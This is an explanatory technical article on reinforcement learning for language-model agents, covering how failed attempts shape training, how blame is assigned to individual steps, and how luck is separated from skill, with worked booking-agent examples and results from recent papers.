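Suppose the agent has to enter the number of paid bags. The correct number is 0, but it enters 1 and the booking fails. The table shows the result of applying the formula once to each of two policies, with a much larger step than real training would use.

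| Bags entered | Policy A before | Policy A after | Policy B before | Policy B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the failed entry) | 60% | 50.4% | 60% | 48.4% |
| 0 (correct) | 30% | 38.3% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 (also wrong) | 10% | 11.3% | 39% | 50.6% |

The score is the same in both cases. Policy A improves because its second choice was correct, while Policy B swaps one wrong answer for another and the correct answer gains almost no probability.

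The most likely alternative also gains more than a proportional share of the probability. Under policy A, 0 was three times as likely as 2 but gained about six times as much. Ren and Sutherland named this effect squeezing in earlier work.

An update on a successful attempt instead raises the probability of the tokens in that answer and lowers the probability of all others, including those that begin a different correct answer. Over many updates, this concentrates the policy on the first solutions it happened to find.

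The factor $1-\pi_y$ weakens the penalty's effect on tokens the model is nearly certain of. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because wrong answers are full of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. But the factor also weakens the effect on confident mistakes. By their formula, a penalty moves the logit of a wrong token with 99% probability only about a twenty-fifth as much as that of one with 50% probability.

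### Training on failures alone

To measure what correct and incorrect answers each contribute, Zhu and colleagues trained models on only the correct answers in one version of the training and only the incorrect ones in another. They used two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each problem. Correct answers scored +1 and incorrect ones −1.

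They judged the results by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. This is more lenient than the measure Yao and colleagues used for customer-service agents, which required every try to succeed. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high pass@256 means that the model can still reach a correct answer somewhere among many varied tries. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder American competition:

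| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without lowering pass@256. Training on successes alone also raised accuracy, but given four or more tries, the model did worse on MATH than it had before training. The AIME figures deserve less weight because the competition has only 30 problems, and the gap between training on failures alone and GRPO at 256 tries is a single problem.

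The contrast was sharper on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering, although Zhu and colleagues switched that mode off. Training on failures alone brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% it scores with long reasoning switched on. Training on successes alone gave no improvement. The model already had the ability, and penalising its short, wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

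Training on failures alone helped at first, but after hundreds of updates performance declined noticeably. This did not happen when Zhu and colleagues also trained on successes at one-tenth of their usual weight.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got less favourable results. They compared training only on successes and training only on failures with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind alone improved the score, though less than both together. On a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, either kind alone made the model worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been through pre-training, training on successes taught the model to guess the answer without reasoning, and training on failures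 led it to produce garbled characters.

We would expect this garbling from the token-level formula if training on failures continued for too long. Each penalty moves probability away from the tokens the model favours, and without successes, no update moves it back towards sensible text. A weak starting model has fewer good alternatives to receive that probability. But a weak start doesn't explain everything, because training on failures alone also damaged DeepSeek's model, which already reasoned well.

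The two groups disagree less about how to combine successes and failures. Tang and colleagues varied the weight given to each when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results when successes had half the weight of failures. They also measured how much of each new answer consisted of word sequences the model had never produced before. That share was highest after training on failures and lowest after training on successes, which fits Zhu and colleagues' account of how each affects variety.

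Failures may also affect training differently when successes are present. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested at each stage of a model's training whether updates from failures or from successes pushed it towards the answers it gave once fully trained. When they trained a model only to avoid certain answers, the updates steadily pushed it towards its final behaviour. Under PPO and GRPO, nearly all of that push came from successes, and failures mostly pushed the other way. Wang and colleagues interpret this opposing push as a restraint that keeps the policy exploring. Findings from training on failures alone may therefore not apply to ordinary training.

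Leaving out the successes makes sense when programs are judged by unit tests, because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove it correct. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) built a training method, NOPO, on this asymmetry in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests in three coding benchmarks were wrong. NOPO penalises failures and never reinforces a program for passing. The penalty fades once the model has become less likely to produce the failed program than the original model was.

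On the CodeContests benchmark, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 only from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. With 512 tries, however, the NOPO model solved 67.0% of problems, compared with 48.5% for the GRPO model and 51.1% for the untrained model. GRPO is therefore the better choice for someone who will make only one attempt, while NOPO is better for someone who can generate hundreds of candidates and test them properly.

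Xu and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves problems the original could not reach, but their figures could also be explained by training that made rare solutions more common. Suppose the original model finds a certain solution once in 5,000 tries. In 512 tries, it has about a 10% chance of finding it. If training makes the solution ten times as likely on each try, that chance rises to 64%.

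### Plausible mistakes

In the table of bag entries, the value of a failure depended on what the policy would try next. It may also depend on the mistake itself. An answer that breaks off halfway and one with a single subtle error both score 0, but the model may already be able to avoid breaking off.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to produce convincing mistakes. They reversed the usual reward, so this model scored highest when its answer was wrong but properly formatted and an automatic judge rated its reasoning as sound. They then paired these wrong answers with correct ones and trained other models, which had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning, to prefer the correct answer in each pair.

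The convincing mistakes helped only a little. Average scores over seven benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 39.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 32.1 to 32.7 for a smaller Qwen model and from 24.5 to 24.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Di and colleagues instead used wrong answers from normal sampling, all three averages fell below their starting points, in one case by almost four points. More failures therefore don't automatically help a model that has already had this kind of training.

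### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets nothing from an all-failure group because the scores are identical, so Feng and colleagues looked for a difference elsewhere. Their method, LENS, penalises each wrong answer according to how confident the model was in it. Confidence here means the average probability of the answer's tokens, calculated as a geometric mean so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $p_{\max}$ is the highest in the group, the penalty in an all-failure group is proportional to

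$$\frac{p_i}{2p_{\max}-p_i}$$

The most confident answer gets a penalty of 1, and an answer with half that confidence gets one-third.

LENS then subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does. In a group with one confident answer and three answers of half its confidence, the average penalty is 0.5. The confident answer ends up with −0.5 and the other three with about +0.17 each, so the update makes three wrong answers more likely. The method has no information about which answer is right. It is based on the assumption that when the policy's preferred answer has failed, less preferred approaches are worth trying more often. Feng and colleagues give these groups a quarter of the normal weight.

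In tests on MATH, LENS raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score to 56.6%, against 54.1% with ordinary GRPO, and its pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. A small Qwen model gained about 1.5 points on a single try. Xu and colleagues' NOPO instead gives a weight of zero to groups in which every attempt failed, because it multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed the tests. They argue that without a single acceptable attempt, there is no sign that penalizing the failures will shift probability anywhere useful. The two methods have not been compared directly, and LENS's gains come from problems that the models could often solve within 16 tries.

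A harder case is a task that the model never solves. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a simple puzzle in which ten paths of ten points each lead out from a centre. The model has to find the path to a named endpoint from a jumbled list of connections. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct answer. They tried a variant of GRPO and three methods that add scores for intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. All four ended with a success rate of zero, although they worked on a smaller puzzle that the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start.

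One of the methods puts more weight on failures when successes are rare. On these puzzles the penalties became so large that the model began repeating the same characters, much like the garbled output Tang and colleagues saw. Keeping the model closer to the original during training prevented the repetition, but then the model learned nothing.

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the hard puzzles by changing the tasks, after changing the algorithm had failed. They made half of the training puzzles easier, with five paths of five points each, and still scored only the final answer. The type of easy puzzle mattered. When the easy puzzles had only two paths, the model learned to explore two and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. When the paths had only two points, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. In both cases it learned to solve the easy puzzles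 but kept failing the hard ones.

Training on the five-by-five puzzles gave the model a habit of searching that carried over to the larger ones, where some of its attempts then began to succeed. Thousands of failures on the larger puzzles could not have taught it that habit. A failed attempt only makes everything the agent did in it less likely, so the policy shifts toward whatever else it was already likely to do.

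## Which step of a failed attempt gets the blame?

GRPO penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally. In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the difficulty of working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result, which is still called the credit assignment problem. He asked whether, if winning a chess game takes a million decisions, each could get one-millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only when the decisions were largely independent, so it would limit a machine to easy problems.

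His cautionary example was a program by Friedberg designed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each of those instructions more likely to come up again in the same position. It learned to solve a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. An instruction usually does something useful only as part of a group, so rewarding instructions one at a time taught the program very little.

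### The same penalty for every step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often uniform blame falls on correct steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, and judged each step separately. Of the 3,252 steps in solutions with a wrong final answer, 1,622 (49.9%) were correct but would receive the same penalty as the mistakes. Of the 1,928 steps in solutions with a right final answer, 350 (18.2%) were wrong but would receive the same reward as the correct ones.

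In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, complained to Patel that when a model tries several wrong approaches before finding the answer, training makes all of them more likely. He described learning from one final score as "sucking supervision through a straw".

The damage is smaller than these figures suggest, because the updates from different attempts partly cancel. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so training barely changes the probability of a step that appears in every attempt, whether the step is right or wrong. The damage falls mainly on steps that appear in only one or two attempts. In a long agent task, that may be nearly all of them, since two attempts that differ at the third turn rarely share steps after that.

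In a survey, Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass/fail score, the signal about each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn problem. This is a rough guide at best, since Zhang also warns that no multiplier based on length applies universally. Zhang also cites a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained on a single score for the whole attempt settled into safe, repetitive behaviour.

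### Blaming the step where the odds fell

A more precise method is to estimate the chance of success before and after each step and blame the steps that lowered it. Suppose the booking agent has found the right flight and has a 0.6 chance of finishing correctly. It confirms the flight with the customer, and the chance stays at 0.6. Then, without checking the free allowance, it tells the customer that the suitcase will cost extra. The chance drops to 0.1, because the agent will probably act on what it said. It books one paid bag, and the chance drops to 0.

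The change at each step is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. With no discount and a final reward of 0, the three errors are 0, −0.5 and −0.1. They add up to −0.6, the final score minus the score expected at the start, and the second step gets five-sixths of the blame.

This depends on the estimates being good. A widely used formula, generalised advantage estimation, lets developers choose how far to trust them. Each step receives its own error plus a share of all the later ones:

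$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

| Step | Chance of success | Uniform blame | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms the flight | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.275 | 0 |
| Says the suitcase costs extra | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| Books one paid bag | 0.1 → 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When λ is 1, the method compares the final score with the value estimated before each step, so the harmless first step still gets the full penalty. Setting λ to 0 removes that penalty entirely, but any error in the value estimates then directly affects how much blame each step gets.

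The estimates usually come from a second network, called a critic, which learns by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step it moves its estimate for the previous situation a little towards its estimate for the new one:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

The critic can therefore learn from a step before the attempt ends. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used an early form of this idea in the 1950s. It compared its rating of a position with the rating it reached by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference.

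A critic for a language model has to reduce thousands of tokens to one reliable number, which is difficult. *VinePPO* (2024) found that the value network in PPO performs poorly in practice. Results on agent tasks are mixed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO completed 54.4% of the tasks, while GRPO, which has no critic, completed 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly better than GRPO, completing 80.4% compared with 77.6%.

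Another way to get step-level credit out of pass/fail results is to train a classifier to tell the steps of successful attempts from those of failed ones. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, did this for robots. They add to the outcome reward a term proportional to

$$\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}$$

where $w^+$ is how often action $a$ in situation $s$ occurs at that point in successful attempts, and $w^-$ is how often it occurs there in failed ones. An action that occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures gets log 3, or about +1.1. With the two figures reversed it gets −1.1, and an action equally common in both gets nothing. A limit on the size of the term keeps rare actions from dominating.

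This made fine-tuning of one large robot-control model about twice as fast. Tsao and colleagues also prove that the extra term never changes which policy is best, but only for deterministic environments. The proof assumes that an action that once led to success can do so again. If chance affects outcomes, a reckless action that succeeded by luck would also earn the bonus.

### Restarting from the middle

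For a mathematics problem, the chances of reaching a right answer from partway through a solution can be estimated without a critic. The model finishes the solution several times from that point, and the share of right endings is the estimate. *VinePPO* uses this share as the value of each intermediate point. It beat standard PPO on several sets of mathematics problems, and its models did better on new problems than PPO-trained models with the same accuracy on the training problems.

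These estimates are right on average, but they are imprecise with only a few restarts. With nine restarts from each point, the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in the booking example would be about 2.6 times its standard error, enough to distinguish it from noise. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 would need around 200 restarts from each point to reach twice its standard error. Every restart also has to run to the end of the task.

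GiGPO, a method from 2025, uses the attempts already made during training. It groups the steps that different attempts at one task took from identical observations, such as the same web page, and compares the scores that followed. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a group can mix steps with different histories. For example, two booking attempts may show the same list of flights even though the agent in one has already misinformed the customer about the suitcase.

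*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses restarts, but fewer of them. A language model compares the successful and failed attempts at a task and proposes the stretch that made the difference. The method then restarts from the beginning and the end of that stretch. If restarts from the end succeed more often, the method adds credit to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in between. This reinforces good decisions but still penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally.

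These comparisons all need some successes. If all the restarts fail, the estimated value is 0 everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish one step from another. GiGPO's outcome-based credit also vanishes when every attempt in a group fails, as *My FAULT* (2026) notes. According to *TRCA* (2026), failed attempts dominate early training, so these methods help least at that stage.

### The few decisions that matter

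Restarting from every step would be wasteful if most steps made no difference. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, tested whether this was true for an agent that answers factual questions by searching for documents. In each of 294 situations from 70 tasks, they had the model choose its next action several times. After each choice, the model completed the attempt by always taking the most likely token, so that the variation in the score came from that one choice.

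In more than half of the situations, the choice had almost no effect on the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the score was above 0.4. For a pass/fail score, that means more than a fifth of the choices led to the less common result. Choosing what to search for and which page to open mattered more than summarising or writing the answer, and the first few decisions generally mattered more than later ones.

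Testing every situation like this during training would cost too much. CARL instead looks for situations where the model is unsure what to do, which it measures by the *entropy* of the possible actions:

$$H(s)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\pi(a_i\mid s)$$

The $a_i$ are sampled actions, and each log-probability is averaged per token so that long actions don't count as more uncertain. Entropy is a fairly rough guide to whether the choice of action matters. The effect size Shen and colleagues report implies that, when a situation where the choice matters is paired with one where it doesn't, the first has higher entropy about 71% of the time.

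CARL starts with one or more complete attempts, then repeatedly branches off from the situation it has explored least relative to that situation's entropy, until it has 16 endings. A situation's value is the average of the values its branches lead to, and an action's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If three actions from one situation lead to values of 1, 0 and 0, the situation is worth 1/3, so the first action gets an advantage of +0.67 and the other two get −0.33 each. CARL updates only on actions that have at least one alternative to compare them with.

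Shen and colleagues tested models on seven sets of questions, using F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL scored 59.2 and GRPO 57.4. CARL updated the model on 72% fewer actions per task than GRPO (32 against 115), but it generated more (141 against 115). In tests with up to 10 actions per attempt, a lighter version of CARL generated about half as many actions as GRPO and scored 57.6 to GRPO's 57.0.

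Shen and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When they kept the branching but gave each action the final score of its attempt, F1 fell from 58.4 to 52.9, well below ordinary GRPO. F1 was 56.2 when they branched at random situations and 57.5 when they updated on every action. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing actions taken from the same situation.

CARL tends to miss mistakes that an agent makes confidently. If the booking agent nearly always enters a paid bag without checking the allowance, its entropy at that point is low. CARL is then unlikely to branch there, and without a branch it won't correct the habit.

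### Judging an action with the result in hand

Hindsight credit assignment estimates how much more likely an action becomes once the result is known. In the earlier choice between checking the allowance and guessing, two-thirds of the agent's successes include a check. Knowing that an attempt succeeded raises the probability of a check from 0.5 to 0.67, a ratio of 1.33. By Bayes's theorem, this ratio is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it:

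$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx1.33$$

The ratio for guessing is 0.67. The same calculation works for failures. A quarter of the failed attempts include a check, so knowing that an attempt failed halves the probability of a check and makes a guess 1.5 times as likely.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, asks the language model itself for the hindsight probability. After an attempt, it adds the successful result to the model's prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action the agent took. It then divides this by the average over the attempt, because the true denominator is too hard to compute, and limits the ratio $\rho_t$ to between 0.8 and 1.2. The credit for a step is

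$$Q_t=\rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$$

where $R$ is the final score and $T-t$ the number of steps still to come. HCAPO compares these values across the group and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%, and attempts shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. The extra scoring took 8.3% of the training time. But GiGPO had already reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, and the improvements over GiGPO are smaller than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper.

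The model tended to give too little credit to preparatory steps, such as walking to a cupboard before taking something out of it. When Tan and colleagues averaged each step's credit with the next step's, the ALFWorld result rose to 96.9%.

When $R$ is 0, $Q_t$ is 0 whatever the ratio, so HCAPO's hindsight judgement can't distinguish the step that caused a failure from the harmless steps around it. It only identifies which steps of a successful attempt deserve credit. The blame on a harmless step in a failed attempt is offset only if that step also appears in successful attempts and gets credit there.

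The ratio is also only the model's estimate of what a successful agent would have done. Zhang notes that knowing the result isn't enough to separate luck from contribution, and recommends checking such estimates against real restarts.

### When the attempt involves tools

Restarting suits mathematics because the rest of the solution depends almost entirely on the text so far. Even there, Zhang warns that feeding the text back in may not restore the model's exact internal state. Repeating the same restart can show how much noise this adds. An agent's next observation also depends on databases, web pages and other people. To restart a booking from the middle, developers would have to restore the airline's database and the simulated customer as well as the conversation. With a real airline, they could not undo a booking or a message the customer had already read.

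Temporal-difference learning doesn't need restarts, because the critic learns from attempts as they happen. Zhang cites AgentPRM, which trains a critic this way and reports eight times the sample efficiency of training one from restarts. But the critic's estimates can be systematically wrong when it can't see something important.

Hidden information also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Zhang distinguishes an agent that had the facts and chose badly from one that lacked a fact it could not get. An agent may also spend a turn searching for information and find nothing, and that search can be a sensible choice even if the attempt then fails. Most credit assignment methods judge all three cases by the result.

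In some cases the records aren't enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an imaginary log in which a hidden coin is tossed before each attempt. The agent happens to take action 1 whenever the coin lands heads and action 0 whenever it lands tails, and every attempt succeeds. It could be that action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails, or that action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads. Action 1 is the better choice in the first case and the worse one in the second, yet both produce the same log. Distinguishing them would require an attempt with action 1 on tails or action 0 on heads.

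Even a perfectly accurate value estimate can blame the wrong party. Suppose the booking agent makes the better choice and checks the allowance, which raises its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. The booking service then goes down for the rest of the attempt, and the chance falls to 0. If the outage arrives with the reply to the agent's check, the change across that step is

$$V(s')-V(s)=\underbrace{Q(s,a)-V(s)}_{\text{the choice: }+0.2}+\underbrace{V(s')-Q(s,a)}_{\text{the outage: }-0.8}=-0.6$$

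where $s'$ is the situation after the outage. The temporal-difference error contains only the total, so a good decision receives a large penalty. As with Duhem's failed predictions, the drop shows that something went wrong without showing what. Restarting after the outage would only confirm that the attempt was lost. To clear the agent, developers would have to go back to the moment before the check and run the same action several times with fresh conditions.

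*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of step-level credit where later events cause most of the variation in results, and keeps more of it where the action itself causes the variation. The method improved results for three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a simulated science laboratory, without a critic or additional attempts. In the choice between checking and guessing, the final score has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the choice and 0.20, or five-sixths, comes from what happens afterwards.

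## Does bad luck average out over many attempts?

In theory, bad luck does average out. An outage that ruins one booking doesn't affect most of the others, so an algorithm that averages over enough attempts will still favour the better plan. But this can take a very large number of attempts, and developers have several ways of reducing that number.

### Skill and luck in a single score

Pan and Schölkopf start *Skill or Luck?* (2024) with two people who pick their own lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers did lead to the prize, but both choices were worth the same on average, so the difference in their winnings was luck.

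To extend this to longer tasks, they treat the environment as a second player, nature, whose moves are the chance events. The agent takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and nature then picks the next situation, $s_{t+1}$. The effect of nature's move is

$$B_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

which is the value of the situation that arose minus the average value of those that could have arisen. With no discount on later rewards, the return $G$ of any attempt then splits exactly into three parts:

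$$G=\underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{starting value}}+\underbrace{\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_t B_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

For the booking that an outage ruined just after the agent checked the baggage allowance, the return of 0 is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8. Suppose that outages are the only thing that can spoil a booking once the agent has checked, and that they hit one attempt in five whatever the agent does:

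| After checking | How often | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service works | 80% | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Service goes down | 20% | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The luck terms average zero because each one measures a departure from its own average. The skill term is +0.2 on every attempt. As the earlier proof showed, the baseline of 0.6 doesn't change the average update. Over many attempts, the average push on checking therefore approaches +0.2, without the algorithm having to identify which attempts an outage ruined.

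"Skill" here includes the occasional slips of a mostly sound policy, which an observer might call bad luck, because training can make them rarer.

### How many attempts it takes

The ruined attempt on its own pushes against checking by 0.6, which is three times the size of the correct average push of +0.2 and in the wrong direction. After a check, the return has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the average over $n$ tries has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt n$. The average push is two standard errors from zero when $n$ is 16. A smaller advantage takes far more tries to detect at that level, about 2,400 if checking raised the success rate only from 60% to 62%.

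Large training runs can reach numbers like these. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing code. In each of 90 rounds, the model made 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, for a total of about 259,000. An attempt scored 1 only if it passed every test. Success on the standard test set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. A model trained with eight attempts per task instead of 32 scored 16.4 points lower, but it also made only a quarter as many attempts in total.

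Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used an even noisier score in *Avalon-M1*. They trained teams of up to nine copies of one model and gave every token written by any member the same advantage. A teammate's mistake is therefore bad luck for the other members. Average results on 16 benchmarks outside the training set still rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

Despite these successes, faults in the environment can still hold back training. Before Pu and colleagues made their servers reliable, training runs levelled off at about 47% on AppWorld. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. The gain was as large as the effect of their main algorithmic choices, though they can't say how much of it came from fewer false zeros and how much from losing fewer attempts. When Ning and colleagues trained their travel-planning agent on live services, its reward showed no clear improvement, so they built a sandbox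 with about a million stored results instead.

Averaging also assumes that the policy keeps trying the plan for long enough, which early bad luck can prevent.

### Taking the luck out of the score

A better baseline can remove some of the luck before any averaging. In the booking example, when the service works, checking always succeeds and guessing succeeds half the time, which gives guessing its overall rate of 40%. The agent does each equally often, so its average success rate is 0.75 when the service works and 0 when it's down. With these baselines, a check gets a push of +0.25 when the service works and no push when it's down. The average push for a check is still +0.2, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.01.

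Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general method of this kind, in which the baseline learns to use events from later in the attempt. But the agent may have caused a later event, for example by provoking a block with a burst of searches. With a baseline of 0 for blocked attempts, the agent would then receive no penalty for those searches. Mesnard and colleagues therefore require the information from later events to be independent of the agent's actions.

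The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* goes much further. During training, its critic can see the final result, the test outcomes and all later turns, while the policy sees only what it normally would. This makes the critic's estimates more accurate, but it appears to break Mesnard and colleagues' condition. In the extreme case, a critic that has seen the final score could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

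Poker researchers faced the same problem when they tried to measure how well their programs played. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a scoring method that corrects for luck. For each card dealt, it adds

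$$\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]-u(o)$$

to the player's winnings, where $u$ is an estimate of how much the player will win, $o$ is the card that came and $a$ ranges over the cards that could have come. Suppose a player expects to break even before the last card, which then raises the estimate to 30 chips. If the player wins 40 chips, the adjusted score is 10.

The odds of each card are known, so these corrections average to zero even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the luck. AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as when to bluff. It also averages over the other private hands the program could have held, since the opponent couldn't see the program's hand and would have acted the same way with any of them.

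In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a single hand's score from about 26 chips to 8, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands to reach the same certainty. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers have since used AIVAT and related methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

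Only part of AIVAT carries over to training. Removing the effects of the program's own random choices helps measure how good a policy is, but training has to learn those effects. Correcting for chance events would still be useful, but it requires known odds, which are available for a deck of cards or a simulator but not for an airline's booking service.

### Giving compared attempts the same luck

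GRPO compares attempts with one another, which can also cancel out luck that the attempts share. An outage that hits only one of eight attempts at a booking makes that attempt look worse than the other seven. But if all eight face the same outage, the differences between their scores depend much more on what the agent did.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) illustrates the benefit with an artificial 100-step task. An early choice leads either to a branch where the reward depends on the agent's last action or to one where a coin toss decides the reward almost immediately. The first branch is worth twice as much to an agent that acts correctly at the end, but agents trained with methods that couldn't carry credit back over so many steps learned to choose the coin toss. When the rewards were very noisy, the paper's own method did best because it compares alternative actions under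 the same noise, which cancels out.

*Luck Is Not Skill* tested the idea on a language model. Its measure of how much there is to gain is the *luck share*,

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance in scores between schedules of chance events and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ the variance within them. The difference between two attempts' scores has a variance of $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ if each has its own schedule and $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ if they share one. Sharing therefore removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the variance.

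The agent was a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. Each training run had 19,200 attempts, in groups of eight. In one version of the training, all eight attempts in a group shared a schedule of tool faults, and in the other each had its own. Each schedule tied faults to particular events, such as the second lookup of a certain order, so attempts that shared a schedule met the same fault at the same event even if they took different routes. The luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training to between 0.44 and 0.53 by the end.

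A separate pair of experiments replaced the tool faults with a grader that wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts. The study ran each version three times with different random seeds:

| | Shared schedule | Separate schedules | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool faults: success during training | 62.9% | 59.2% | +3.7 points |
| Tool faults: final success | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 points |
| Grader errors: success during training | 86.4% | 86.2% | +0.3 points |
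| Grader errors: final success | 89.4% | 88.0% | +1.4 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The study registered its criteria in advance, apart from one disclosed pilot run. To count as faster learning, sharing had to raise average success during training by at least 3 points and do so for every seed. Sharing missed this criterion in both experiments. Under tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one seed lost 0.2 points. Under grader errors, there was almost no gain.

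The final gain under tool faults was positive for all three seeds, but it ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points. Repeating one of the grader-error runs on another type of hardware changed success during training by 5 points, so differences between machines may also matter. The gain is encouraging, but three seeds and one small model are not enough to establish that shared luck speeds up learning.

Sharing a schedule can also give every attempt in a group the same score, which produces no update. A severe fault can make all eight attempts fail, and a mild one can let all eight succeed. More than half of the groups with shared tool faults had identical scores, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate faults.

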